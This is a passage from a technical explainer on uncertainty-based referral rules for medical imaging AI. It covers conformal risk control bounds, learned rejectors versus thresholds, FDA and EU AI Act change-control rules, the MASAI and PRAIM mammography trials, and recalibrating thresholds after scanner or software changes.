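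Their method also covers rules with several parameters, such as separate cut-offs for calling a patient healthy and calling a patient diseased. Pairs of cut-offs have no single natural order, so the hospital has to choose an order, learn one from extra data or accept the correction. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing two parameters together. It guarantees both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage, and returns "infeasible" if no pair qualifies.

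A weaker guarantee takes fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the average error over many repetitions of the whole process of drawing calibration cases, setting the threshold and meeting the next patient. When each case counts as either an error or not, their rule picks the laxest threshold for which

(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.01

Here 99 cases without an error are enough, as are 299 cases with two errors. But an individual hospital whose calibration sample happens to contain unusually few errors can end up with an error rate above 1%.

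In one of their experiments, a model outlined polyps in images of the gut, and the method set its cut-off on 1,000 images so that it would miss 10% of the polyp area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly symmetric, a little under half of the splits missed more than 10%, though some of the spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images.

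Conformal risk control also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. Missed cancers meet this condition, because sending a woman to a reader can't make the model miss her cancer. But a stricter setting can raise the error rate among unreferred cases. If the model is wrong on 2 of 100 unreferred cases and a stricter threshold refers 50 of the correct ones, the rate rises from 2% to 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when the condition fails, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

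*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that replaces each case's loss at a given threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but it is wasteful if the loss often rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead measures how stable the chosen threshold is. Let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one calibration case is left out. For a target error rate α below one half, the guaranteed limit becomes

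α + 2(1 − α) × (average K) / (n + 1)

With a 5% target, 999 calibration cases and an average K of 5, the limit is 5.95%. K is usually small when the uncertainty score ranks the model's errors well, so a score that ranks them poorly can also make a threshold harder to validate.

### A bound on a learned rejector

These methods take the score as given and look for a cut-off. A developer who also has to learn the score faces a harder problem, which Jitkrittum and colleagues analyse in their Lemma 4.2. It applies to a post-hoc rejector that estimates the reader advantage, and it limits how far the result falls short of the best possible rule, counting both errors and referral costs. With high probability,

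shortfall ≤ 2 × √(approximation error + estimation error)

The approximation error is the average squared gap between the true reader advantage and the best estimate that the developer's chosen type of function can produce. It does not shrink with more data, because it comes from patterns the function can't represent or inputs it never receives.

The estimation error comes from choosing the function on a limited sample. Its main part grows with √(log N / n), where n is the number of validation cases and N, the covering number, is roughly how many functions are needed to have one close to every function of the chosen type. A larger network therefore usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and appears under another square root in the bound, so halving its contribution takes 16 times as much data.

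The lemma is too loose to set a sample size. The target and the estimate both lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can be as large as 4. If a developer chooses among a million functions with 10,000 validation cases, the main part of the estimation error alone puts the limit on the shortfall at 1.83 errors per case, although a system can make at most one. Actual rejectors do much better than this, but even the small network described above overfitted in one of the experiments. A developer can find out how good a particular rejector is only by testing it on fresh cases.

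### Rare disease

A limit on the overall error rate can be useless in screening. In a programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a model that calls every woman healthy misses every cancer but is wrong on only 0.6% of women, so it meets a 1% limit. The programme needs a separate limit on the share of cancers that the model clears without referral.

Only women with cancer count towards that limit. To show with 95% confidence that a frozen system misses at most 1% of cancers, the programme needs 299 cancers with none missed. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 49,800 women. With the Bonferroni correction, choosing among 20 thresholds raises the figure to 99,500, and choosing among a million rejectors raises it to about 278,800. The weaker conformal guarantee needs 99 cancers, or 16,500 women. A programme that wants the 299-cancer guarantee for two age groups separately needs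 299 cancers in each.

The hospital can reach 299 sooner by collecting old images from women who turned out to have cancer. But it can't use those images to estimate how many healthy women the system would refer, so it also needs an ordinary sample. Cancers from an archive may also be easier to see than those the system will have to assess, especially if the archive contains only cancers that a reader found.

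The rarity of cancer is a greater problem for a reader-aware rejector than for a threshold rule, because the rejector has to learn from the few cancers that the model misses. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 women in a training set have cancer and the model misses ten of them. If the reader would have caught six of those ten, the rejector has six examples of missed cancers that a reader would find. A threshold rule ranks cases without reader records, so the programme can use all 60 cancers to set the cut-off.

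### Thresholds overfit too

A hospital that picks the cut-off that performs best on a group of patients and reports its accuracy on the same patients will overstate that accuracy, even though it has fitted only one number, because a cut-off can perform best partly by chance. If a test's true sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and true specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) are both 84%, picking the best cut-off on 40 patients makes both appear to be about 90%. With 200 patients, they appear to be about 86%.

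Cut-offs chosen from small samples of real patients also vary widely, and their sensitivity tends to be overestimated. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* tested this on the PHQ-9, a screening test that produces a single score. The best cut-off in a large population was a score of 8 or higher. In samples of 100 people drawn from that population, the best-looking cut-off ranged from 2 to 21, and sensitivity was overestimated by 6.4 percentage points on average. In samples of 1,000, the cut-offs still ranged from 5 to 11, and the average overestimate was 1.8 percentage points. Specificity estimates stayed within 1 percentage point of the true value.

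When the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 beforehand, average accuracy in the samples matched accuracy in the population. So the number of fitted parameters matters less than whether the test cases were used to choose them. A hospital that tunes its threshold on the validation set and reports the uncorrected result has weaker evidence than one that tests a frozen neural network on new patients.

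A threshold has far fewer ways to overfit than a learned rejector. In the PHQ-9 study, 1,000 people were enough to bring the average overstatement below 2 points. The amount of data needed to fit a rejector depends on how many kinds of case it must distinguish and how often each occurs.

### Why crude rules can win on small samples

Psychologists met the same trade-off decades ago. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a comparison of ways to predict teachers' later ratings of 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon, using an entrance exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. A statistical model with weights fitted to half the students had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings when tested on new students. Putting the three measures on the same scale and adding them with equal weights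 gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though that comparison included only 23 students.

Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable on small samples, and gives a rule of thumb that they need 15 to 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights. This example is a single small dataset, and half of its 111 students gives about 18 per predictor, which is within that range. Equal weights were sensible only because somebody had already picked relevant measures and knew that a higher value on each was a good sign. A threshold rule similarly depends on knowing that readers help most where the model is least certain.

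The general explanation is the trade-off between bias and variance. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is how far off the estimate is on average, and variance is how much it changes from one sample to another. A simple rule tends to have high bias and low variance, while a flexible rule tends to have the reverse. In Lemma 4.2, the approximation error corresponds to the bias and the estimation error to the variance.

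Suppose that a human reader is right on 90% of images overall but only 80% of blurred ones. A simple referral rule assumes 90% accuracy everywhere, so its estimate for blurred images has a squared error of 0.10², or 0.01. A learned rule estimates the accuracy from n past readings of blurred images, with an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 / n, which equals 0.01 at n = 16. The learned estimate is therefore better on average only when there are more than 16 such readings.

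The crossover comes much later when a reader's accuracy on a kind of image is closer to their overall average. If the reader is right on 85% of blurred images, it takes 51 readings, and at 88% it takes 264. A rejector that distinguishes 50 kinds of image, each with accuracy 5 points from the reader's average, would therefore need about 2,550 readings from that reader, spread evenly over the kinds, before its separate estimates beat the average. Rare kinds would take the longest because a hospital has the fewest readings of them.

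## What medical-device regulators ask of a referral rule

Software that clears medical images is a medical device in both the United States and the European Union, so a hospital can't install a referral rule just because it has passed the hospital's tests. Even if thresholds are easier to audit and reset than learned rejectors, the regulators' texts only partly support the idea that they are easier to get past a regulator. Neither the American guidance nor the EU's AI Act sets a lower standard of evidence for thresholds. But both make it easier to change a device if the manufacturer described the change in advance, which is easier to do for a new threshold than for a retrained network.

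### Changing a device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new 510(k). Retraining a rejector can easily be such a change, and so can moving a referral threshold, which changes how many sick patients the model marks as healthy without a human reader.

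A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application for each. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

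This guidance is final, but it is not binding. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's own statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The guidance covers AI devices in general and has no separate rules for referral. Applied to the two kinds of rule, a plan would probably look like this:

| Part of the plan | Moving a threshold | Retraining a reader-aware rejector |
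|---|---|---|
| Intended change | The lowest and highest permitted thresholds | Which parts of the network may change, and what may trigger retraining |
| Data | New cases with established diagnoses | The same, plus new records of readers' answers |
| Method | How to choose a threshold within the range | The training procedure and the checks for overfitting |
| Test | Limits on errors and on the referral rate | The same limits, on cases kept out of training |
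| Release | Who approves the change, and how to return to the old setting | The same |

The largest practical difference is what the manufacturer can test before applying to the FDA. Suppose a plan permits any threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 on a frozen model. At 0.25 the model decides the most cases alone, so it also clears the most cancers without a reader. If the manufacturer shows that the model clears an acceptable share of cancers at 0.25, the share is acceptable at every permitted threshold, and the FDA can see the result before approving the plan.

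A manufacturer can't do the same for a rejector that it will retrain next year on records that don't exist yet. The FDA can review only the training procedure and the test that the future version must pass.

However, the shortcut bounds only the cancers that the model clears, not all the cancers that the whole system misses. A lower threshold also sends readers some images that the model would have correctly called cancer, and a reader may call some of them healthy. The manufacturer therefore still needs evidence about the readers, even though the rule doesn't use it.

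The FDA's other main text on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers the whole life of a device, from design to monitoring after sale. Its appendices include an example model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well. The text is still a January 2025 draft labeled "Not for implementation". An earlier FDA list put the final version in the second tier of priorities, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. A manufacturer that designs a referral system around the current draft may therefore have to adjust it when the final text comes out.

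### An operating point that the FDA authorised

IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, is a public example of a fixed operating point. In April 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. For a usable photograph, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should return for screening in 12 months.

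The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of the patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. Staff receive an answer instead of a score, so they cannot change this operating point by moving the cut-off.

The FDA also created a new category for this type of software. Manufacturers in this category must have a protocol that describes the size of change in technical specifications that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA was therefore asking manufacturers to think ahead about changes years before its guidance on change control plans.

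IDx-DR is only a partial precedent for these referral rules. Its cut-off separates healthy patients from sick ones, so it refers every patient with a positive result to a specialist, however certain the software is. An uncertainty threshold would instead refer the photographs on which the software is unsure. IDx-DR does show that the FDA will authorise software that clears patients without human review at a fixed operating point, based on a prospective study of that operating point.

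### What the AI Act requires

The EU regulates referral software under its device law and, from a later date, under the AI Act. According to Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical tool is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. Software that informs a diagnosis normally needs such an assessment, so a system that clears mammograms would ordinarily be high-risk.

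The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives medical-device manufacturers more time than the original AI Act did. Their new deadline is 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that this gives them 12 more months. The new deadline for other high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, is 2 December 2027.

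The delay has much to do with missing standards. A manufacturer that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Nobody can yet say exactly how a manufacturer of a referral system will demonstrate accuracy or human oversight.

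The Omnibus did not change Articles 12 to 15, which contain most of the duties that bear on a referral rule. In the table, the middle column paraphrases the Act and the right-hand column gives inferences about referral.

| Article | What the manufacturer must do | What it probably means for a referral rule |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Log each referral with its score and cut-off |
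| 13, transparency | State the tested accuracy and any changes fixed in advance in the instructions | State the error rates at each permitted threshold, or the plan for retraining |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Give staff a way to examine cases that the model decided alone |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Declare accuracy, keep performance consistent, and control feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Control what a rejector learns from its own referrals |

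Article 14 of the EU AI Act is hard to apply to any system that decides cases without a human reader. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular situation, but nobody looks at an image that the model has cleared. Regularly checking a sample of unreferred cases and having a way to switch the system off might be enough, since the Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy. The Act leaves this unresolved for referral, whether the system uses a threshold or a learned rejector.

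Article 15 of the Act requires manufacturers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence a learning system's future inputs. A rejector that keeps learning after sale seems to fall under this duty, because readers answer only the cases it refers and its new reader records come only from those cases. If it wrongly estimates that readers are poor at blurred images, it stops referring those images, collects no further answers on them, and the error goes uncorrected. The duty does not apply to a fixed threshold or to a rejector that the manufacturer freezes before sale.

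A manufacturer must also document the quality of its training data, including the images used to train the diagnostic model. For a reader-aware rejector, the training data also includes the readers' past answers, which are personal data about the radiologists when the records name them. The Omnibus confirms that EU data protection law continues to apply in such cases.

### Changes fixed in advance in the EU

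Like the FDA, the EU allows a manufacturer to plan changes. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the manufacturer didn't plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the manufacturer fixed in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

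Under this definition, neither a planned range of thresholds nor a planned retraining of a rejector would be a substantial modification. The Act does not distinguish between the two, but as in the United States, a threshold has the advantage that the manufacturer can document the performance of every permitted setting at the start.

Device law separately requires a manufacturer to get its assessment body's approval for changes to an approved device that could affect safety or performance, and the AI Act's exemption doesn't remove that duty. A change to a hospital system's threshold might therefore fall within the AI Act's terms and still need approval under device law.

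Legal 500 explains that the Act will cover high-risk systems sold before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and that it treats systems used by public authorities separately. Neither the Act nor Legal 500's account specifies whether a new referral threshold counts as a significant change. Changing a threshold, which is a single stored number, seems less likely to count than adding a trained rejector, but a change that doubles the number of patients cleared without a human reader would be hard to call minor.

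The two sets of rules may also overlap less by 2028. The Omnibus makes the Act's technical requirements part of the assessment that a device already undergoes. It also lets the European Commission limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Those articles cover transparency, oversight and accuracy, but not planned changes, which fall under Article 43.

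The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by revising the device laws and changing their place in the AI Act. The Parliament's health committee adopted its own position on 3 December 2026. It wants to remove requirements that the AI Act and device law duplicate, and to let manufacturers make certain updates without repeating the full assessment, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. Depending on which updates qualify, the second change could help manufacturers whether they use uncertainty thresholds or learned rejectors.

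The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in inspections, but the concern is reasonable for software that clears patients without a human reader. These changes are not law yet, and a manufacturer planning a system today has to work from the Omnibus.

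### MASAI: a cut-off in a randomised trial

Regulators describe the evidence a manufacturer should produce, and breast screening provides an example of such evidence for a simple cut-off. The largest randomised test is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned women, with equal probability, to this standard reading or to a workflow built around Transpara, a commercial AI system.

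Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, designed so that about a tenth of examinations get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. The rule therefore determined whether a case got one reader or two, and a radiologist read every case.

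Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, reported results for about 106,000 women:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women called back for tests | 1.5% | 1.4% |
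| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than the control group's screening, with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues therefore reported in 2026 on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The AI-supported group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women), and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000).

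The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers than reading without AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just within the limit, but the result doesn't establish that the workflow reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

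In screening, a cancer-risk score and an uncertainty score rank nearly all cases in the same order. Even if all 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women were in the highest-scoring tenth, the average chance of cancer there would be only 6.4%. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is greatest when the chance of a yes is 50%, so for almost every woman a higher risk also means more uncertainty. The exceptions are the few images with obvious cancers, where the risk is high and the uncertainty low. MASAI's cut-off also sends those to two readers, which an uncertainty threshold might not do.

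MASAI tested a whole workflow at one setting. It didn't compare a cut-off of 10 with one of 9 or 8, so it doesn't show that 10 is the best choice. It also doesn't separate the effect of the cut-off from the effects of the marks on the images and the radiologists' knowledge of the score. For example, a radiologist reading alone may look more carefully at an examination they know scored 9. The trial used one AI system in one region of Sweden, so a programme with different equipment or readers would need its own evidence.

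### PRAIM: two cut-offs in routine screening

PRAIM, a German study, tested a rule with two cut-offs under less controlled conditions. It followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann et al., 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI software, Vara MG, and 260,739 women had at least one reader who used it.

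The software marked examinations below the lower cut-off as normal. For those above the upper cut-off, it activated a "safety net", which showed an alert with the suspicious area and asked for a second look if the radiologist judged the images normal. Examinations between the cut-offs got no label. The software marked 56.7% of examinations as normal and activated the safety net for 1.5%.

Radiologists still read every examination, including those marked normal. The cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% after adjustment (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists called back 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. With AI, 17.9% of the women called back had cancer, compared with 14.9% without.

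The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. This is close to the difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between the groups, although the second radiologist might have found some of those cancers anyway. If the safety net produced most of the gain, the benefit came from questioning readers' decisions on a few very suspicious images, which is a different task from choosing cases the model can't handle.

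Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the results. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read the images and how suspicious the software rated them, but adjustment cannot remove every such difference. The 2025 results also did not include interval cancers, and Vara, which sells the software, employed some of the researchers. PRAIM is therefore weaker causal evidence than MASAI, though it covers more sites and readers.

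Neither study tested a model that decides cases alone. PRAIM doesn't show what would happen if a programme left unread the 56.7% of examinations the model marked normal, because radiologists could overrule that label and sometimes did. A manufacturer that wanted to clear those women without a reader would need a prospective study of that workflow, as IDx-DR had for its own.

### Learned rejectors and the absence of a precedent

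The American and European texts discussed here and the two screening studies give no example of an authorised device whose referral rule was trained on readers' answers. This is weak evidence that no such device exists, because guidance and legislation do not list devices, and a manufacturer's public summary may describe its algorithm too briefly to show how it selects cases.

Regulators do not bar such a rule. The FDA's guidance on change control plans applies to AI-enabled devices generally, and the AI Act explicitly provides for systems that keep learning. But the manufacturer of a reader-aware rejector would have no trial like MASAI to cite. It would have to show that the rejector works with the readers who will use it, and its change plan would have to cover the arrival of a new radiologist, a routine event that, on paper, the plan for a fixed threshold can leave out.

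## Resetting the threshold when patients or equipment change

A hospital that uses a fixed threshold may not need to plan for a new radiologist, but it does need to plan for a new scanner. The model computes its scores from the images, so a new machine, a software update or a different mix of patients can change which cases the system refers, even if the model and threshold stay the same. Advocates of threshold rules point out that the hospital can then reset one number instead of retraining a network. Whether this works depends on how the change affected the scores' ranking of cases.

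### What a new threshold can repair

A one-sided rule, which refers every patient whose estimated risk of disease is above a threshold, is the easiest to reset. Suppose a new scanner makes the model slightly overestimate every patient's risk. The model calculates each risk p from a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the scanner adds 0.5 to every logit. A threshold at 10% risk (a logit of −2.20) then has to move to 15.5% (a logit of −1.70) for the system to refer the same patients as before.

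Resetting the threshold also works for any distortion that keeps the cases in the same order. If the scanner changes each score s to g(s), and g always increases with s, the old threshold t becomes g(t). This is a calibration failure, in which the probabilities are wrong but the ranking is right.

A ranking failure is different. Suppose that the threshold is 0.20 and three patients have these scores:

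| Patient | Score on the old scanner | Score on the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The system refers only case C on the old scanner, but on the new one any threshold that refers C also refers case B. The hospital can get back to one referral by choosing a threshold of 0.40, but the reader then sees B instead of C. A hospital that checks only its referral rate would not notice that the referred case had changed.

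The AUC (or AUROC) is the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Changing the scores without changing their order leaves the AUC the same. If the referral rate jumps on a new machine but the AUC doesn't change, resetting the threshold will probably be enough.

### Why an uncertainty threshold is harder to reset

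An uncertainty threshold refers cases in the middle of the scale, between a lower and an upper cutoff. For example, a rule might refer every case with a logit between −1.2 and 1.2, which corresponds to a predicted probability of disease between 0.23 and 0.77. This is the same as a single threshold of 0.23 on the uncertainty score. Suppose the new scanner adds 0.5 to every logit.

| Original logit | New logit | Who decided before | Cut-off still at 1.2 | Cut-off raised to 1.65 | Separate cut-offs at −0.7 and 1.7 |
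|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −1.5 | Model | Model | Reader | Model |
| −1.5 | −1.0 | Model | Reader | Reader | Model |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Reader | Reader | Reader | Reader |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | Reader | Model | Reader | Reader |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | Model | Model | Model | Model |

No single cut-off restores the original referrals. With the old cut-off, the model now calls the case originally at 1.1 diseased without a reader. That case is now at 1.6, so the hospital has to raise the cut-off above 1.6 to refer it again. But the higher cut-off also refers the case originally at −2.0, which is now at −1.5 and which the model used to clear alone.

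The scanner kept the order of the cases by risk but changed their order by uncertainty, which depends on the distance from 0. Before the shift, the case at 1.1 was closer to 0 than the case at −2.0. After the shift, their distances are 1.6 and 1.5, so the second case is now closer.

The hospital can correct this by using two separate cut-offs, −0.7 and 1.7, or by subtracting 0.5 from every logit before applying the old rule. Either way, it has to know the size and direction of the shift, which it can't work out from the referral rate alone. The correction is harder for a model with more than two possible answers, because each answer can have its own shift.

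### Referral that fails on photographs from another country

Something similar happens with real images. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained models on photographs from the United States to detect diabetic retinopathy and tested them on 2,929 photographs from India. They then referred the photographs with the most uncertain predictions and measured the AUC on the rest. The AUC should rise as the system refers more photographs.

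For a standard network, the AUC on the Indian photographs fell as the system referred more cases, from 0.94 with no referrals to 0.91 when it referred half of them and 0.82 when it referred 70%. On American photographs, the same network's AUC was lower without referral, at 0.87, but averaged 0.91 across referral rates. The network could therefore rank Indian patients by disease very well and still choose the wrong ones to refer. Referral did improve its accuracy on the Indian photographs, from 0.86 without referral to an average of 0.90 across referral rates.

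Monte Carlo dropout did not solve the problem. Its AUC on the Indian photographs was 0.96 with no cases referred but averaged 0.86 across referral rates. Other Bayesian methods also failed, to varying degrees. Averaging over many versions of a network can show where they disagree, but here the model gave confident wrong answers.

Srivastava and colleagues traced the failure to healthy eyes with high disease scores. On the Indian photographs, the logits of healthy eyes had a long tail on the "diseased" side of the boundary. The model called some healthy eyes diseased with more confidence than it had in any of its correct "healthy" answers. Even at high referral rates, the system kept those photographs and referred many that it had correctly but less confidently called healthy.

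Their simplest remedy, split referral, ranks the two groups of predictions separately. To refer 30% of all cases, the system refers the most uncertain 30% of those it calls healthy and the most uncertain 30% of those it calls diseased. In effect this gives each side its own cut-off, and it needs neither correct diagnoses nor retraining. For a newer type of network, the results averaged across referral rates were:

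| Images | Measure | Ordinary referral | Split referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian retinal photographs | AUC | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Indian retinal photographs | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Chest X-rays from a different source | AUC | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Chest X-rays from a different source | Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.84 |

On the American photographs, where nothing had shifted, split referral made almost no difference. Srivastava and colleagues also proved that split referral makes accuracy rise steadily with the referral rate, even if the predicted probabilities are badly wrong, provided that a higher predicted probability always goes with a higher observed frequency of disease. A hospital can reset a one-sided threshold under the same condition.

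Split referral doesn't fully undo a shift, however, because it divides the cases at a boundary that has also moved. In the example above, suppose the original logits are spread evenly between −4 and 4, so the original rule refers the 30% of cases between −1.2 and 1.2. After the shift, an ordinary cut-off that still refers 30% covers the cases originally between −1.7 and 0.7. Split referral covers those originally between −1.55 and 0.85, which is still far from the intended range.

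A more thorough remedy was retraining the network with unlabelled photographs from India so that it would ignore differences between the sources. This raised the average AUC on Indian photographs to 0.98, but lowered it on American ones from 0.93 to 0.90. The two collections also differ in cameras, image quality, patients and share of diseased eyes, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference caused the failure.

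### Mammography thresholds after a change of machine

Breast screening has better evidence about equipment, because screening services record dates, machine types and later diagnoses. The systems in these studies would call a woman back for more tests if her cancer risk score were above a cut-off. A screening service could use the same cut-off to decide which examinations a radiologist reads.

Researchers ran a commercial system called Mia on 55,916 past screening examinations from Grampian, in north-east Scotland. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had called back 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the examinations well, but the threshold was wrong for these machines.

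The manufacturer then used some of the Grampian examinations to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938, which worked only part of the time. At four of the five mammography machines, the callback rate jumped, on dates that differed between machines. The image file headers showed that each jump followed an update of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia itself had not changed. Its monthly callback rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% of women on the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new. The first radiologist's accuracy barely changed after the update.

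The researchers therefore used one threshold for each version, 0.2712 before the update and 0.4319 after it. On 45,444 examinations that had played no part in setting the thresholds, the results were:

| | Callback rate | Cancers found, out of the 303 found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, manufacturer's threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First radiologist | 5.4% | 261 |

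The reset removed about 16,000 callbacks but caused 21 cancers to be missed. Changing a threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so a service that resets it after an update has to decide how many missed cancers it will accept to keep callbacks manageable.

Using one threshold for several machines can also rank patients wrongly, even if each machine ranks its own patients perfectly. If machine 1 gives systematically higher scores than machine 2, a healthy woman on machine 1 may outrank a woman with cancer on machine 2. Separate thresholds fix this. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a Swiss study, compared the two approaches on examinations from six sites and three types of machine. According to University of St. Gallen's *Neue Publikation in Insights into Imaging*, a common threshold flagged 18.6% of examinations, while machine-specific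 thresholds flagged 12.7% with better screening performance. One type of machine produced much lower scores than the others, and differences in age and breast density didn't explain the gap. The dataset had only 130 cancers across the three types, so the individual thresholds are uncertain.

### A reset during live screening

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report a reset in a working service. They ran Google's mammography system alongside normal screening at two London services, without letting it affect any woman's care. The starting thresholds came from examinations about eight years old. After roughly two weeks, the researchers reviewed the callback rates and raised the thresholds:

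| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI callback rate before the reset | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI callback rate after the reset | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was a callback rate at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 narrowly met this target after the reset. Service 2 was still 5.3 points above, partly because its human readers had become more selective in the meantime.

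The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new examinations, which suggests that the system still ranked examinations as well as before and only its calibration had drifted. But the researchers counted only cancers found in the screening round itself, so this AUC would not have fallen if the system had become worse at ranking cancers that the human readers missed.

Newer equipment probably explains part of the drift. In the older data, the system called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can compensate for moderate drift, which they don't quantify, but that a large change in how machines take the images may require retraining. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, a Swedish study, sets a threshold on one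 manufacturer's images and applies it to another's. A hospital could use the same design to look in advance for the point where drift becomes too large for a new threshold to correct.

### Correcting scores without diagnoses

Correct diagnoses arrive slowly, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust scores without them. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes one method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, which Roschewitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method compares the distribution of scores on the new machine with a reference distribution and stretches the new one to match.

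Suppose 90% of examinations scored below 0.30 on the old scanner and 90% score below 0.45 on the new one. The method converts a score of 0.45 to 0.30. It matches other percentiles the same way and interpolates linearly between them. The hospital can then keep its old threshold. Because the method corrects the scores instead of the cut-off, it also fixes the symmetric uncertainty rule, which a new cut-off alone could not fix. In the logit example, it would learn to subtract 0.5.

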